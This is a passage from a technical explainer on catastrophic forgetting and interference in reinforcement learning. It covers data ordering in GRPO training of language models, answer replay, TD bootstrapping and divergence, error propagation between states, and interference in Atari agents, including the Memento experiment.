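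The recorded runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

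Drawing the questions at random therefore does not keep the effective data fixed. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers with this probability:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, sample a group of answers to each question and score each answer against the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the group provides no learning signal. For eight independent answers, each with probability p of being right, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at 0.95, and 8% at 0.99. A question therefore drops out of most updates as the model masters it, while updates for other questions continue to change the same weights. The answers used for training also change, because the current model generates them.

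Shen and colleagues collected all the answers with a positive advantage from six such runs. They then trained the original model on these answers for one pass, using ordinary supervised learning. One copy was trained on the answers in the order the run had produced them, and another on the same answers shuffled. The models had between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and the questions were logic puzzles, competition mathematics or programming problems.

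Performance on a separate set of questions was measured by pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. Pass@64 is much more sensitive to skills that a model has almost lost. If the chance of solving a question falls from 2% to zero, pass@1 falls by only 2 percentage points, but pass@64 falls from about 73% to zero.

To separate learning from forgetting, they recorded each question's pass@1 at intervals during training and calculated two averages over all questions:

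attained gain = best pass@1 so far − pass@1 at the start

unrecovered loss = best pass@1 so far − pass@1 now

If pass@1 for a question starts at 20%, rises to 80% and ends at 50%, the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30, which leaves a net improvement of 30 points. An overall score can therefore rise even as the model loses the ability to answer many questions it could once answer.

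In the results below, the first number in each pair is for the original order and the second for the shuffled order. Pass rates are percentages, and gains and losses are percentage points.

| Questions and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
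| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The original order caused more forgetting than shuffling did, with a larger unrecovered loss in all six cases. For Llama on coding, the loss was almost three times as large, and pass@64 was 6.4 points lower. The original order also produced a larger attained gain in every case. In two cases, logic and coding with Qwen2.5, the extra gain outweighed the extra loss and gave a better final pass@1.

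In the Llama coding experiment, Shen and colleagues also measured the loss on the training answers. Both copies fitted new answers about equally well. On answers from earlier in training, the shuffled copy's loss stayed lower, while the other copy's loss levelled off and then rose slowly. This is more direct evidence of forgetting than the test scores.

To check whether the model was forgetting only because mastered questions had dropped out of the data, they repeated the experiment with the correct answers from all-correct groups included. The original order still caused more unrecovered loss in all six cases, such as 12.5 points compared with 4.1 for Llama on coding.

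### What the experiment isolates

Both copies started with the same weights and trained on the same answers, with the same supervised loss and settings. Neither used rewards, negative examples or value estimates. The difference in forgetting must therefore come from the order of the answers, which the original model's learning had produced. Reinforcement learning can produce data in a harmful order, even if its update rule isn't then used to train on that data.

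Supervised training in the original order also caused a similar amount of forgetting to the live runs. Unrecovered loss was higher under ordinary GRPO in four of the six cases and lower in the other two. This suggests that the order could account for much of the forgetting in live training. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training used different learning rates and batch sizes, and the live runs also learned from wrong answers.

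Both the mix of questions and the way the model answered them changed during the original run. Shuffling removed both shifts at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also let the copy see answers from late in the run near the start of its training, which no live agent could do. The recorded data contained only successful answers, so the experiment did not test for forgetting caused by learning from failures.

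Measurement error may inflate the losses as well. The best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the true best, so a model can appear to have forgotten something when its ability never changed. Shen and colleagues describe correcting for this by choosing the best checkpoint with half of the answers and scoring it on the other half. The comparison between orders is less affected than the absolute losses, because noise is present in both copies.

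### Bringing old answers back in live training

An agent can train again on its earlier answers during learning, though it cannot mix in answers it has not yet generated. Shen and colleagues first tested this kind of reuse in supervised training, where they kept the new batches in their original order and added a batch of earlier answers to each. This reduced unrecovered loss and raised pass@64 in all six cases, but raised pass@1 in only three.

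They then added the same idea to GRPO by storing successful answers and, at each step, also training the model to reproduce some of them. They favoured answers to questions with low recent success rates, where a lost solution might be hard to find again. Below, "standard" means GRPO without the stored answers and "replay" means GRPO with them.

| Questions and model | Pass@1, standard / replay | Pass@64, before training / standard / replay | Unrecovered loss, standard / replay |
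|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5 3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
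| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Compared with standard training, replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight cases and raised pass@64 in all eight. On mathematics and coding, standard training improved pass@1 but left pass@64 well below its starting level, because the models answered some questions more reliably but lost rare solutions to others. Replay prevented most of this decline, leaving pass@64 slightly below its starting level.

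The live results are weaker evidence about the cause than the comparison of orders. The replay runs took the same number of gradient steps but trained on additional correct answers at each step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training data. The attained gain was also smaller with replay in all six mathematics and coding cases, so part of the reduction in forgetting came with less learning. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues expect the same mechanism in larger models but note that greater capacity may reduce interference.

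Letter arithmetic is the one case in which replay increased unrecovered loss, and it shows most clearly how an agent's own behaviour can stop it from learning. The model had to work out which digit each letter stood for in an addition, and it initially got only 0.4% of answers right. Under standard training, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. By then, it had lost some of the solutions it could occasionally find, so it no longer produced correct answers to learn from. The share of training questions with nonzero advantages fell rapidly to zero.

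Unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points in that run, because a model that rarely solves a question has little pass@1 to lose. But even a small loss can make correct answers much rarer in the training data. With groups of 16 answers, a question that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 15% of groups. If the success rate falls to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain one. Replay kept the rare successes in the training data, and the model reached a pass@1 of 58.6%, compared with 31.8% under standard training.

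## Moving targets: learning values from the network's own estimates

A correct answer stays correct when a language model trains on it again. With bootstrapping, however, the target for a value estimate can change even when the recorded experience is the same, because an update for one state can change the targets for others.

### The TD update beside a fixed label

Suppose state s₁ always leads to state s₂ and brings a reward r. The network again has fixed features, φ₁ for s₁ and φ₂ for s₂, and its value estimates are w·φ₁ and w·φ₂. With a fixed label y for s₁, one gradient step adds this to the weights:

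α (y − w·φ₁) φ₁

Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces y with the reward plus the discounted estimate for s₂:

α (r + γ w·φ₂ − w·φ₁) φ₁ = αδφ₁

Both steps raise the estimate for s₁ by αδ|φ₁|², where |φ₁|² is the inner product of φ₁ with itself. With a fixed label, the error shrinks by the same amount. The TD step also changes the estimate for s₂ by αδ φ₁·φ₂, and γ times that change goes into the target. Subtracting the change in the estimate from the change in the target gives

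change in TD error = −αδ (|φ₁|² − γ φ₁·φ₂)

The features used earlier, φ₁ = (1, 1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1, 1), give |φ₁|² = 2 and φ₁·φ₂ = 1. With a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, one update reduces a TD error of 1 to 0.45, whereas with a fixed label the same update would reduce the error to 0.

The example becomes more worrying if training stays on s₁. Suppose the reward is 1 and the episode ends after s₂ with no further reward, so the true values of s₁ and s₂ are 1 and 0. All weights start at zero, so the estimate for s₂ is correct at the start.

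| Steps on s₁ | Fixed label of 1: estimates for s₁ and s₂ | Bootstrapped target: estimates for s₁ and s₂ | TD error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.45 and 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.65 and 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Many | 1 and 0.5 | 1.82 and 0.91 | 0 |

Interference damages the estimate for s₂ in both cases. With the fixed label, the damage stops at 0.5 because s₁ has no error left. With the bootstrapped target, the rise in the estimate for s₂ raises the target for s₁, and the next correction to s₁ raises the estimate for s₂ again. Training then ends with a TD error of zero on s₁ but wrong estimates for both states.

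Alternating between the two states removes the extra damage. Each step on s₂ returns its estimate to 0, which returns the target for s₁ to 1. The error on s₁ then falls by three quarters per round, as it would with fixed labels. In this example, bootstrapping makes interference worse only while the successor state is not being trained. The harm from a moving target therefore depends on the order of the data and on which states the agent visits.

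Learning also slows when a state's features overlap with its successor's. Successive states often look nearly the same. Suppose their features have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.99, and γ is also 0.99. A step that would completely correct the error against a fixed label then leaves 98% of the TD error, and halving the error takes 35 such steps.

Moving targets need not be harmful in themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that a network can use a half-learned estimate of a later stage to learn useful features for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own. In their setup, the targets are updated after every gradient step. Their proof covers a constructed family of tasks in which each stage has its own weights, so an update for one stage can't disturb the estimates for the next. This result supports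 the view that the harm comes from combining moving targets with shared weights.

### When the error grows

If γ φ₁·φ₂ is larger than |φ₁|², the TD error grows with every step. This can happen only when the successor's feature vector φ₂ is longer than φ₁, because the inner product of two vectors of equal length is at most their squared length.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the simplest case, from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Each state has one feature, 1 for s₁ and 2 for s₂, so a single weight w gives the estimates w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w starts at 1 and training uses only s₁, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. The target is the discounted estimate for s₂, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the TD error is 0.8. The step raises w to 1.4, which increases the TD error to 1.12. After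 ten steps w is about 29, whereas a fixed label of 0 would have halved w at each step. The weight diverges for any γ above 0.5.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the combination behind this example the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping makes the target depend on the estimate for s₂.
- Function approximation, here the single shared weight, lets an update for s₁ change that estimate.
- Off-policy learning, which estimates values for a policy other than the one that supplied the data, can leave s₂ with too few updates to correct the change.

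Removing any one of them fixes the problem in this example. A fixed label would pull w to 0, and with a lookup table, updating s₁ would not change the estimate for s₂. Under its own policy, the agent visits s₂ several times for each visit to s₁, and those extra updates bring w back to 0.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, show how the three parts interact in a network. For a small step, averaged over the data, the change in the value of any state and action x is approximately

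α × sum over all y of (overlap of x and y) × (share of y in the data) × (TD error at y)

The overlap is the inner product of the output gradients. Because the factors multiply, a problem with one can magnify a problem with another. If an action is missing from the data, the network sets its value only by generalising from other examples. A network that generalises widely may raise that value. Bootstrapping then raises the targets of earlier states, and the updates to those states raise the missing action's value further.

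Regression avoids this loop because its objective, the average error against fixed labels, stays the same throughout training. TD learning treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient, but the resulting update changes the target. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the lack of a fixed objective as the root cause of divergence. It also notes that TD learning with a linear function converges when the data come from the policy being evaluated. For networks, *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) reports that guarantees covering sampled experience and periodically refreshed targets are still scarce.

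Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extend the one-transition formula to the whole dataset used in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored experience without collecting more. They build a matrix from γ times the overlaps between successors and training examples, minus the overlaps among the training examples. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the TD errors grow. The theory assumes very small updates and a preferred action that has stopped changing, but its predictions were precise. In one run, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step.

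### Divergence and forgetting are different failures

Deep Q-networks combine all three parts of the triad, yet they often learn well. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how common divergence is by training variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings with three runs each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

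Plain Q-learning exceeded this limit in 61% of runs. Estimates often climbed above a million, but they usually came back below 100, and none became infinite. Less bootstrapping helped, as 94% of the Q-learning runs exceeded the limit when targets used only one real reward before the network's estimate, compared with 21% when they used ten. Larger networks exceeded it more often than small ones (67% against 53%), the opposite of what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected.

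Part of the inflation comes from Q-learning using the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and interference has shifted each estimate up or down by 1 at random. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average, even though the shifts average zero. When an older copy of the network chose the action and the current network estimated that action's value, the share of runs with soft divergence fell from 61% to 33%.

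Divergence and inflated estimates can occur without forgetting. In the example with features 1 and 2, the weight would diverge even if the network had never learned anything correct. In some Q-learning runs, estimates were around 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well, probably because the actions kept roughly the right order. Forgetting can also occur without divergence, as when Liu and colleagues' agent lost its skill in room one while learning ordinary values in room two.

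Divergence and forgetting are easy to confuse because value estimates that explode usually ruin old knowledge as well. A retention test would detect the loss but not its cause. A simple check for divergence is to compare the estimates with the largest value the rewards allow, though this misses errors that stay within the limit.

### How damage reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping can spread a single error even when the estimates don't diverge. Suppose an agent always crosses a row of states from left to right and stores each state's value in a separate table entry, so changing one entry doesn't directly change the others. Some outside event then raises the estimate for the last state by 1. If γ is 0.9, the next update gives the state before it a target that is 0.9 too high. The state before that gets a target 0.81 too high, then 0.73, and so on. With γ at 0.99, the error is still half its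 original size 69 states back.

If training corrects the last state's value first, the targets for the states before it are right again and the error does not spread. If training updates the earlier states first, their values become wrong too, and each needs another update after its successor's value has been corrected. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the worst case, where an agent visits a state often but the state's value stays wrong because the agent does not visit the successor that supplies its target. In a classifier, damage to the output for one photograph does not change the training labels of the others.

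In a network, updates toward these wrong targets also interfere with other states, which adds to the build-up of churn that Tang and Berseth describe.

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) showed how errors spread under TD learning. A simulated agent wandered at random through a flat space with walls and reward zones, and a network learned to predict values from the agent's coordinates. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates but may have very different values, and networks fit such sharp changes badly. Penedones and colleagues trained on the same 100 recorded trajectories in two ways. When the network learned from the rewards that actually followed each state, its errors stayed close to the walls. When it used TD learning, they spread far into the rooms. In a layout with two unconnected rooms, the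 true value was zero throughout the room without rewards, but TD learning overestimated it.

They also solved a simple case exactly. States form a line, all true values are zero, and the network is forced to give the first state a value of 1. If the agent steps away from that state 40% of the time and towards it 60% of the time, their formula gives an error five states away that is 21% of the error at the first state when γ is 0.9, and 80% when γ is 0.99.

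The data in these experiments were fixed and came from the policy being evaluated, so the errors spread without off-policy learning or a changing policy. Forgetting didn't cause these errors, since the network had never fitted the values near the walls. But an error caused by forgetting would enter the targets in the same way.

Errors in the network's estimates are passed on fewer times when each target includes more steps of real reward. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes agents that evaluate several actions as one chunk. For chunks of h actions and a discount factor γ, the term that measures accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99 and h is 5, this factor is about 20 instead of 100.

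### Classifiers and agents on the same pictures

These examples suggest that bootstrapping should make interference more destructive. Bengio and colleagues tested how networks change under value learning, and their results don't fully match that expectation.

Bengio and colleagues' closest comparison with supervised learning is a picture task, in which they trained value-learning agents and ordinary classifiers on two image collections. The classifiers see whole photographs, while the agents uncover them through a movable window of 8 by 8 pixels and have up to 20 steps to choose the correct class from ten. The experiments used between 20 and 50,000 training pictures and networks of various sizes.

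They then compared the alignment of the output gradients with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training pictures and on new ones. Classifiers with stronger alignment had a larger gap, with a correlation above 0.9. But in value learning, once there was enough data, agents with weaker alignment generalised worse. Larger networks had weaker alignment in value learning but stronger in classification.

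Bootstrapping may not explain all of this reversal. Bengio and colleagues also used fixed labels to train networks to predict house prices and robot joint torques. Across all the runs, these networks resembled the value-learning agents more than the classifiers. Some of the difference could come from predicting a quantity instead of choosing a class.

### What one update did to neighbouring states

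Bengio and colleagues better isolate the target's effect in their experiments with recordings of an expert agent playing three Atari games. After an update for one state, they measured the change in squared TD error on states up to 30 steps before and after that state in the same trajectory.

Three of the training methods used fixed targets. One used the recorded rewards that followed the state, and another used the expert network's value for that state. The third added the next reward to the expert network's value for the following state. This is a one-step target like Q-learning's, except that the network being trained doesn't affect it. With these targets, an update usually also reduced the error on neighbouring states, especially those within ten steps.

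When the networks learned from their own estimates by Q-learning, the benefit to neighbours was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. It was slightly negative with two of the four optimisers, SGD and RMSProp. The likely cause is that the targets came from a network that was still learning. The one-step form of the target cannot be the cause, because fixed one-step targets behaved almost exactly like direct regression to the expert's values.

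Updates helped neighbouring states somewhat more in agents that learned from their own play for 10 million steps than in networks trained by Q-learning on the expert's recordings. The difference was already there in the first 500,000 steps, so the longer training did not explain it. In these games, then, generating its own data did not make an agent's updates less helpful to neighbouring states.

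In another test, they varied the amount of bootstrapping with TD(λ), a method that averages targets of different lengths. At λ = 0, the target uses one real reward and then the network's estimate. As λ approaches 1, the target approaches the rewards that actually followed. At λ = 0.9, it uses ten real rewards on average before the estimate. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients of neighbouring states became more similar as λ rose and bootstrapping decreased. This graded effect, measured on the same recorded play, is stronger evidence that bootstrapping reduces gradient alignment than the comparison with classifiers.

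### Weak generalisation is not greater damage

These measurements weaken the simple explanation that bootstrapping makes each update more destructive. An average effect close to zero means an update neither helped nor harmed its neighbours much. According to the linear formula, a network with little overlap between states should forget less than one that generalises widely.

The results do not show that value learning is safe from forgetting. The measurements covered states within 30 steps, while an agent that forgets may lose skills it uses in very different parts of a game. An average near zero can also result from large gains and losses that cancel. A change in loss depends on the errors as well as on how much the representations overlap, so updates can fail to reduce the loss at neighbouring states even when the overlap is strong.

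That last possibility is central to the explanation that Bengio and colleagues propose. They give the example of two sequences of value estimates, with no rewards and γ equal to 1:

- For 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, every estimate with a successor is too low compared with its target, so the TD errors are all +1. If the states overlap strongly, one update improves all of them.
- For 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors alternate between +1 and −1. The average size of the error is the same, but an update that helps one state harms the next.

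A network's estimates vary irregularly while it learns, and bootstrapping builds those irregularities into the targets. Bengio and colleagues argue that neighbouring states with opposite errors then gradually push their gradients out of alignment. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks with strongly aligned gradients and frequent changes in the sign of the error performed much worse than the others. The explanation fits the data, but Bengio and colleagues say that the mechanism is still not fully understood.

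Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that TD learning corrects errors that differ between successive states before it corrects errors the states share. Take two states that always lead to each other, with γ = 0.9. If both estimates are too high by 1, both targets are too high by 0.9, so the TD errors are only 0.1 in size. If one estimate is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the TD errors are 1.9 in size. Early in training, the network therefore mainly fits sharp local differences, which it does by separating states, and it learns the broad pattern that would support generalisation only later. Learning from the actual rewards corrects both kinds of error at the same rate.

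Lyle and colleagues measured the result by updating a network on one state at a time and recording the changes at many others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained networks updated more like a lookup table than untrained networks did. Networks trained without any reward, whose targets contain no sharp differences, kept generalising widely. The researchers suggest that the weaker generalisation may even make learning more stable.

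Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found contrary evidence in *DR3*. They trained networks offline on 1% of a deep Q-network's experience in two Atari games and tracked the inner product of the features for successive state-action pairs (φ₁·φ₂ in the formula for the TD error). The inner product stayed low when the network learned from actual rewards but kept rising under Q-learning, even after the average value had settled. They link this growth to poor final performance.

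The inner product grew when the target used freshly sampled actions that might not appear in the data, even if they were sampled from the policy that had produced the data. The network receives no direct training on the values of actions missing from the data. A variant that always bootstrapped from the action recorded at the next step kept the inner product nearly as low as regression did, so bootstrapping alone did not cause the growth.

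The conflict with the other two papers may come partly from how similarity was measured. An inner product can grow because the feature vectors get longer, without the states becoming more alike, and Kumar and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer and immediate successors. Their networks also had very little data. Still, the papers agree that value learning changes a network's representations in ways that regression on similar experience does not, but they disagree on whether neighbouring states end up closer together or further apart.

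### Learning a policy without values

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, waits until an episode ends and then changes the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed that action. These rewards are recorded, not estimated by the network, so a damaged estimate for one state cannot corrupt the targets for others. When Bengio and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents on the picture task, the reversed relationship between alignment and generalisation mostly disappeared.

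The other causes of forgetting remain even without a value function. A policy network still shares weights between states, successive observations are similar, and the states an agent visits change as it learns. Shen and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, which uses no value function, and the models lost the ability to answer questions they had once solved.

Many policy-gradient methods also learn a value function to reduce the noise in their updates. Lyle and colleagues compared two such methods on a set of games with randomly generated levels. Their version of proximal policy optimization used one network for both the policy and the value function, while the other method used separate networks. The separate value network behaved more like a lookup table than the policy networks did, at least early in training. In several games, keeping the value function's gradients out of the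 policy network also made it generalise more between states early on.

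## Rare states and rare rewards: forgetting within a single task

An agent can take millions of steps and still gather little data about the parts of its task that matter most. Its data are then sparse. This can mean that rewards are few, that the agent seldom visits the states where its choice matters, or that each reward carries less information than a label would. (Sparse representations are a separate matter.)

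Montezuma's Revenge is the usual example. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps a player must take to earn the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. A deep Q-network that explored by occasionally acting at random still scored zero after 200 million frames of play.

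A label that picks one of 1,000 equally likely classes carries about 10 bits of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and if the agent earns it in only 1% of attempts, it carries an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. When a model writes several answers to a question, right-or-wrong rewards provide at most one bit per answer. A written example answer contains far more information, though much of it has nothing to do with the task. Having little information slows learning, but it doesn't cause forgetting by itself. The network forgets what it learned about a state when updates for other states overwrite it.

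### How much survives between visits

Suppose an agent has learned the right action in some state, and each update on other states erases 0.1% of what remains of that knowledge. After n such updates, the agent retains a fraction 0.999ⁿ. With 100 updates per episode, an agent that sees the state every 10 episodes retains 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, by the next visit, while one that sees it every 100 episodes retains about 0.005%.

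Going back more times does not solve this if the gaps stay the same. Suppose each visit restores half of what is missing. After many visits, the agent's knowledge settles into a cycle:

| Visits to the state | Kept between visits | Level just before a visit | Level just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Every 10 episodes | 37% | 23% | 61% |
| Every 100 episodes | 0.005% | practically 0 | 50% |

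In the last row, the agent learns the state again from nothing every time.

The calculation assumes that every update erodes the knowledge in the same direction. If each update instead changed the knowledge by 0.1% in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out. After 10,000 updates, they would typically add up to about 10%, so the agent would keep most of what it knew.

This assumption does not hold for the image classifier described earlier, which makes 5,000 updates between one showing of a photograph and the next. If each update erased 0.1% of what remained of its learning from that photograph, less than 1% would be left by the next showing. The classifier learns anyway because updates for other photographs of the same class mostly help. Rarity therefore does serious damage only when the updates in between work against what was learned. This can also happen in supervised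 learning. Small language models trained by Huang and colleagues, for example, forgot a rare task between its appearances.

The rate of forgetting can also change with practice. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with proximal policy optimization to cross a small grid with walls. Once it succeeded 80% of the time, the experimenters moved it to an empty grid until its success rate on the walled grid fell to 10% or less, then repeated the cycle. In six runs, the agent took longer to forget as training went on. In the other runs, it forgot and relearned at a fairly regular pace. Assuming a constant rate of forgetting would fit these other runs but overstate long-run forgetting in the six.

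### States that become rare because the agent avoids them

An agent that learns to avoid a mistake also stops collecting data about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple game to show what can happen as a result. A player can step left or right on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each step earns a reward equal to the player's height, but going over the edge ends the episode. The best policy is to stay high and turn back before the edge.

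A deep Q-network soon learned to do this. With further training, however, it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling off occasionally for as long as it trained. In cart-pole, the same kind of agent settled at a constant failure rate. Lipton and colleagues attribute these failures to forgetting. As the agent improves, its falls make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer and eventually drop out of it, leaving no training data to keep the estimated values near the edge low.

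Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the agent did no better when the researchers drew the disastrous states from memory more often. They had more success when they trained a second network to predict danger, using equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and used its predictions to lower the first network's targets. This also changed the rewards the agent learned from, so it does not show that a better memory would have been enough. The value of a position also drops abruptly at the edge of the hill, and networks fit such drops badly even when they have the data.

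### How rare success makes interference worse

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct comparison with supervised learning, using a model small enough to solve exactly. An agent faces two situations and has two actions. Each situation has a different right action, which earns a reward of 1. The policy has one weight for each situation and a third weight, shared by both, that favours one action over the other. Changing the shared weight to improve the policy in one situation makes it worse in the other, and the cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5.

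Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in the two situations. Under REINFORCE, an action that earns no reward causes no update here, so the average update for a situation is proportional to the agent's chance of success in it. With labels, the network learns from every example, even if it would have chosen wrongly. For small steps, p₁ changes at these rates:

learning from rewards: p₁(1 − p₁) × [2p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)]

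learning from labels: p₁(1 − p₁) × [2(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂)]

Swapping the subscripts gives the rates for p₂. Suppose p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.5. With labels, p₁ rises at a rate of 0.117 and p₂ at 0.025, so the network improves in both situations. With rewards, p₂ rises at 0.103 but p₁ falls at 0.006, so the agent gets worse in the situation it already handled badly, even though the weights and their overlap are the same as with labels.

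Once the agent has mastered the second situation, its updates there fade and the first can recover, but by then success in the first may be very rare. If p₁ has dropped to 0.01 while p₂ is practically 1, p₁ rises a hundred times more slowly from rewards than from labels. The agent's total reward then plateaus for a long time. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul, Borsa and colleagues gave each situation its own network, or had the agent choose actions uniformly at random while learning. With eight situations there were more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

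The model has no bootstrapping and no sequence of states, so neither can cause the difference. It still includes the loop between an agent's behaviour and its data, because the agent learns only from its own successes. As in the letter-arithmetic experiment, even a little forgetting can then stop the agent from finding the rewards it needs.

### A second network that continues where the first stalled

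Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested whether interference causes plateaus in full-sized games. They first trained Rainbow, a deep Q-network with several improvements, on Montezuma's Revenge, adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent quickly reached a score of about 6,600 and then stopped improving, even with much more training.

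They then trained a second agent of the same design, starting every episode from the position where the first had stalled and using only what happened after that point. They called it the Memento agent, after a film about a man with amnesia who has to act without knowing how he got where he is. Because the two agents had separate weights, what the second learned about the later rooms could not damage the first one's play in the earlier ones. The second agent reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum score of 14,500.

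Splitting the game between two agents doubles both the total training and the total number of weights. Fedus and colleagues therefore trained the original agent for longer, and separately trained one with as many weights as the two agents combined. They tried each with several lengths of value target and five random seeds, and none reliably got beyond the old plateau. The original agent's replay buffer also contained experience from beyond the plateau, so the agent had at least reached that part of the game.

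To repeat the experiment across the whole set of Atari games, they needed an automatic way of choosing the starting point. They took a recorded episode from the first agent's buffer, found the highest score it reached, and started the second agent from the earliest state with that score. This time they left out the bonus for unfamiliar states. The results were as follows, each compared with an ordinary agent of the same kind:

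| Change | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow agent from the highest-scoring state | 25.0% |
| Second deep Q-network from the highest-scoring state | 17.0% |
| One Rainbow agent trained twice as long | 3.3% |
| One Rainbow agent with twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

About three quarters of the games improved with either kind of agent. Even some games without obvious stages improved, such as Breakout, where the player uses a paddle and ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The second Rainbow agent needed 5 million frames to match the median gain that the single agent made in 200 million extra frames. The result for doubled capacity is less certain than the others because a caption in the same paper reports no median improvement.

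Fedus and colleagues blame most of the failures on the starting point, which was sometimes a position no agent could escape. When they used several starting states for each game, a larger share of games improved, but the median gain fell to 11.9%. They note that this test is harder because the second agent faces more varied situations.

### What training on one part of a game does to the others

The plateau experiment compares final scores, which many things can affect. Fedus and colleagues also measured interference more directly in four games. They divided each game into segments, each containing all the moments when the player had the same score. They trained a Rainbow agent on one segment at a time and recorded how the TD error changed in every segment. The results form a matrix with a row for each segment used in training and a column for each segment tested. The diagonal entries show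 the effect of training on the segment used, and the rest show the effects on the other segments.

They held the target network fixed during each measurement, so the agent was doing ordinary supervised regression on its own stored experience. Any interference that appeared therefore did not require moving targets.

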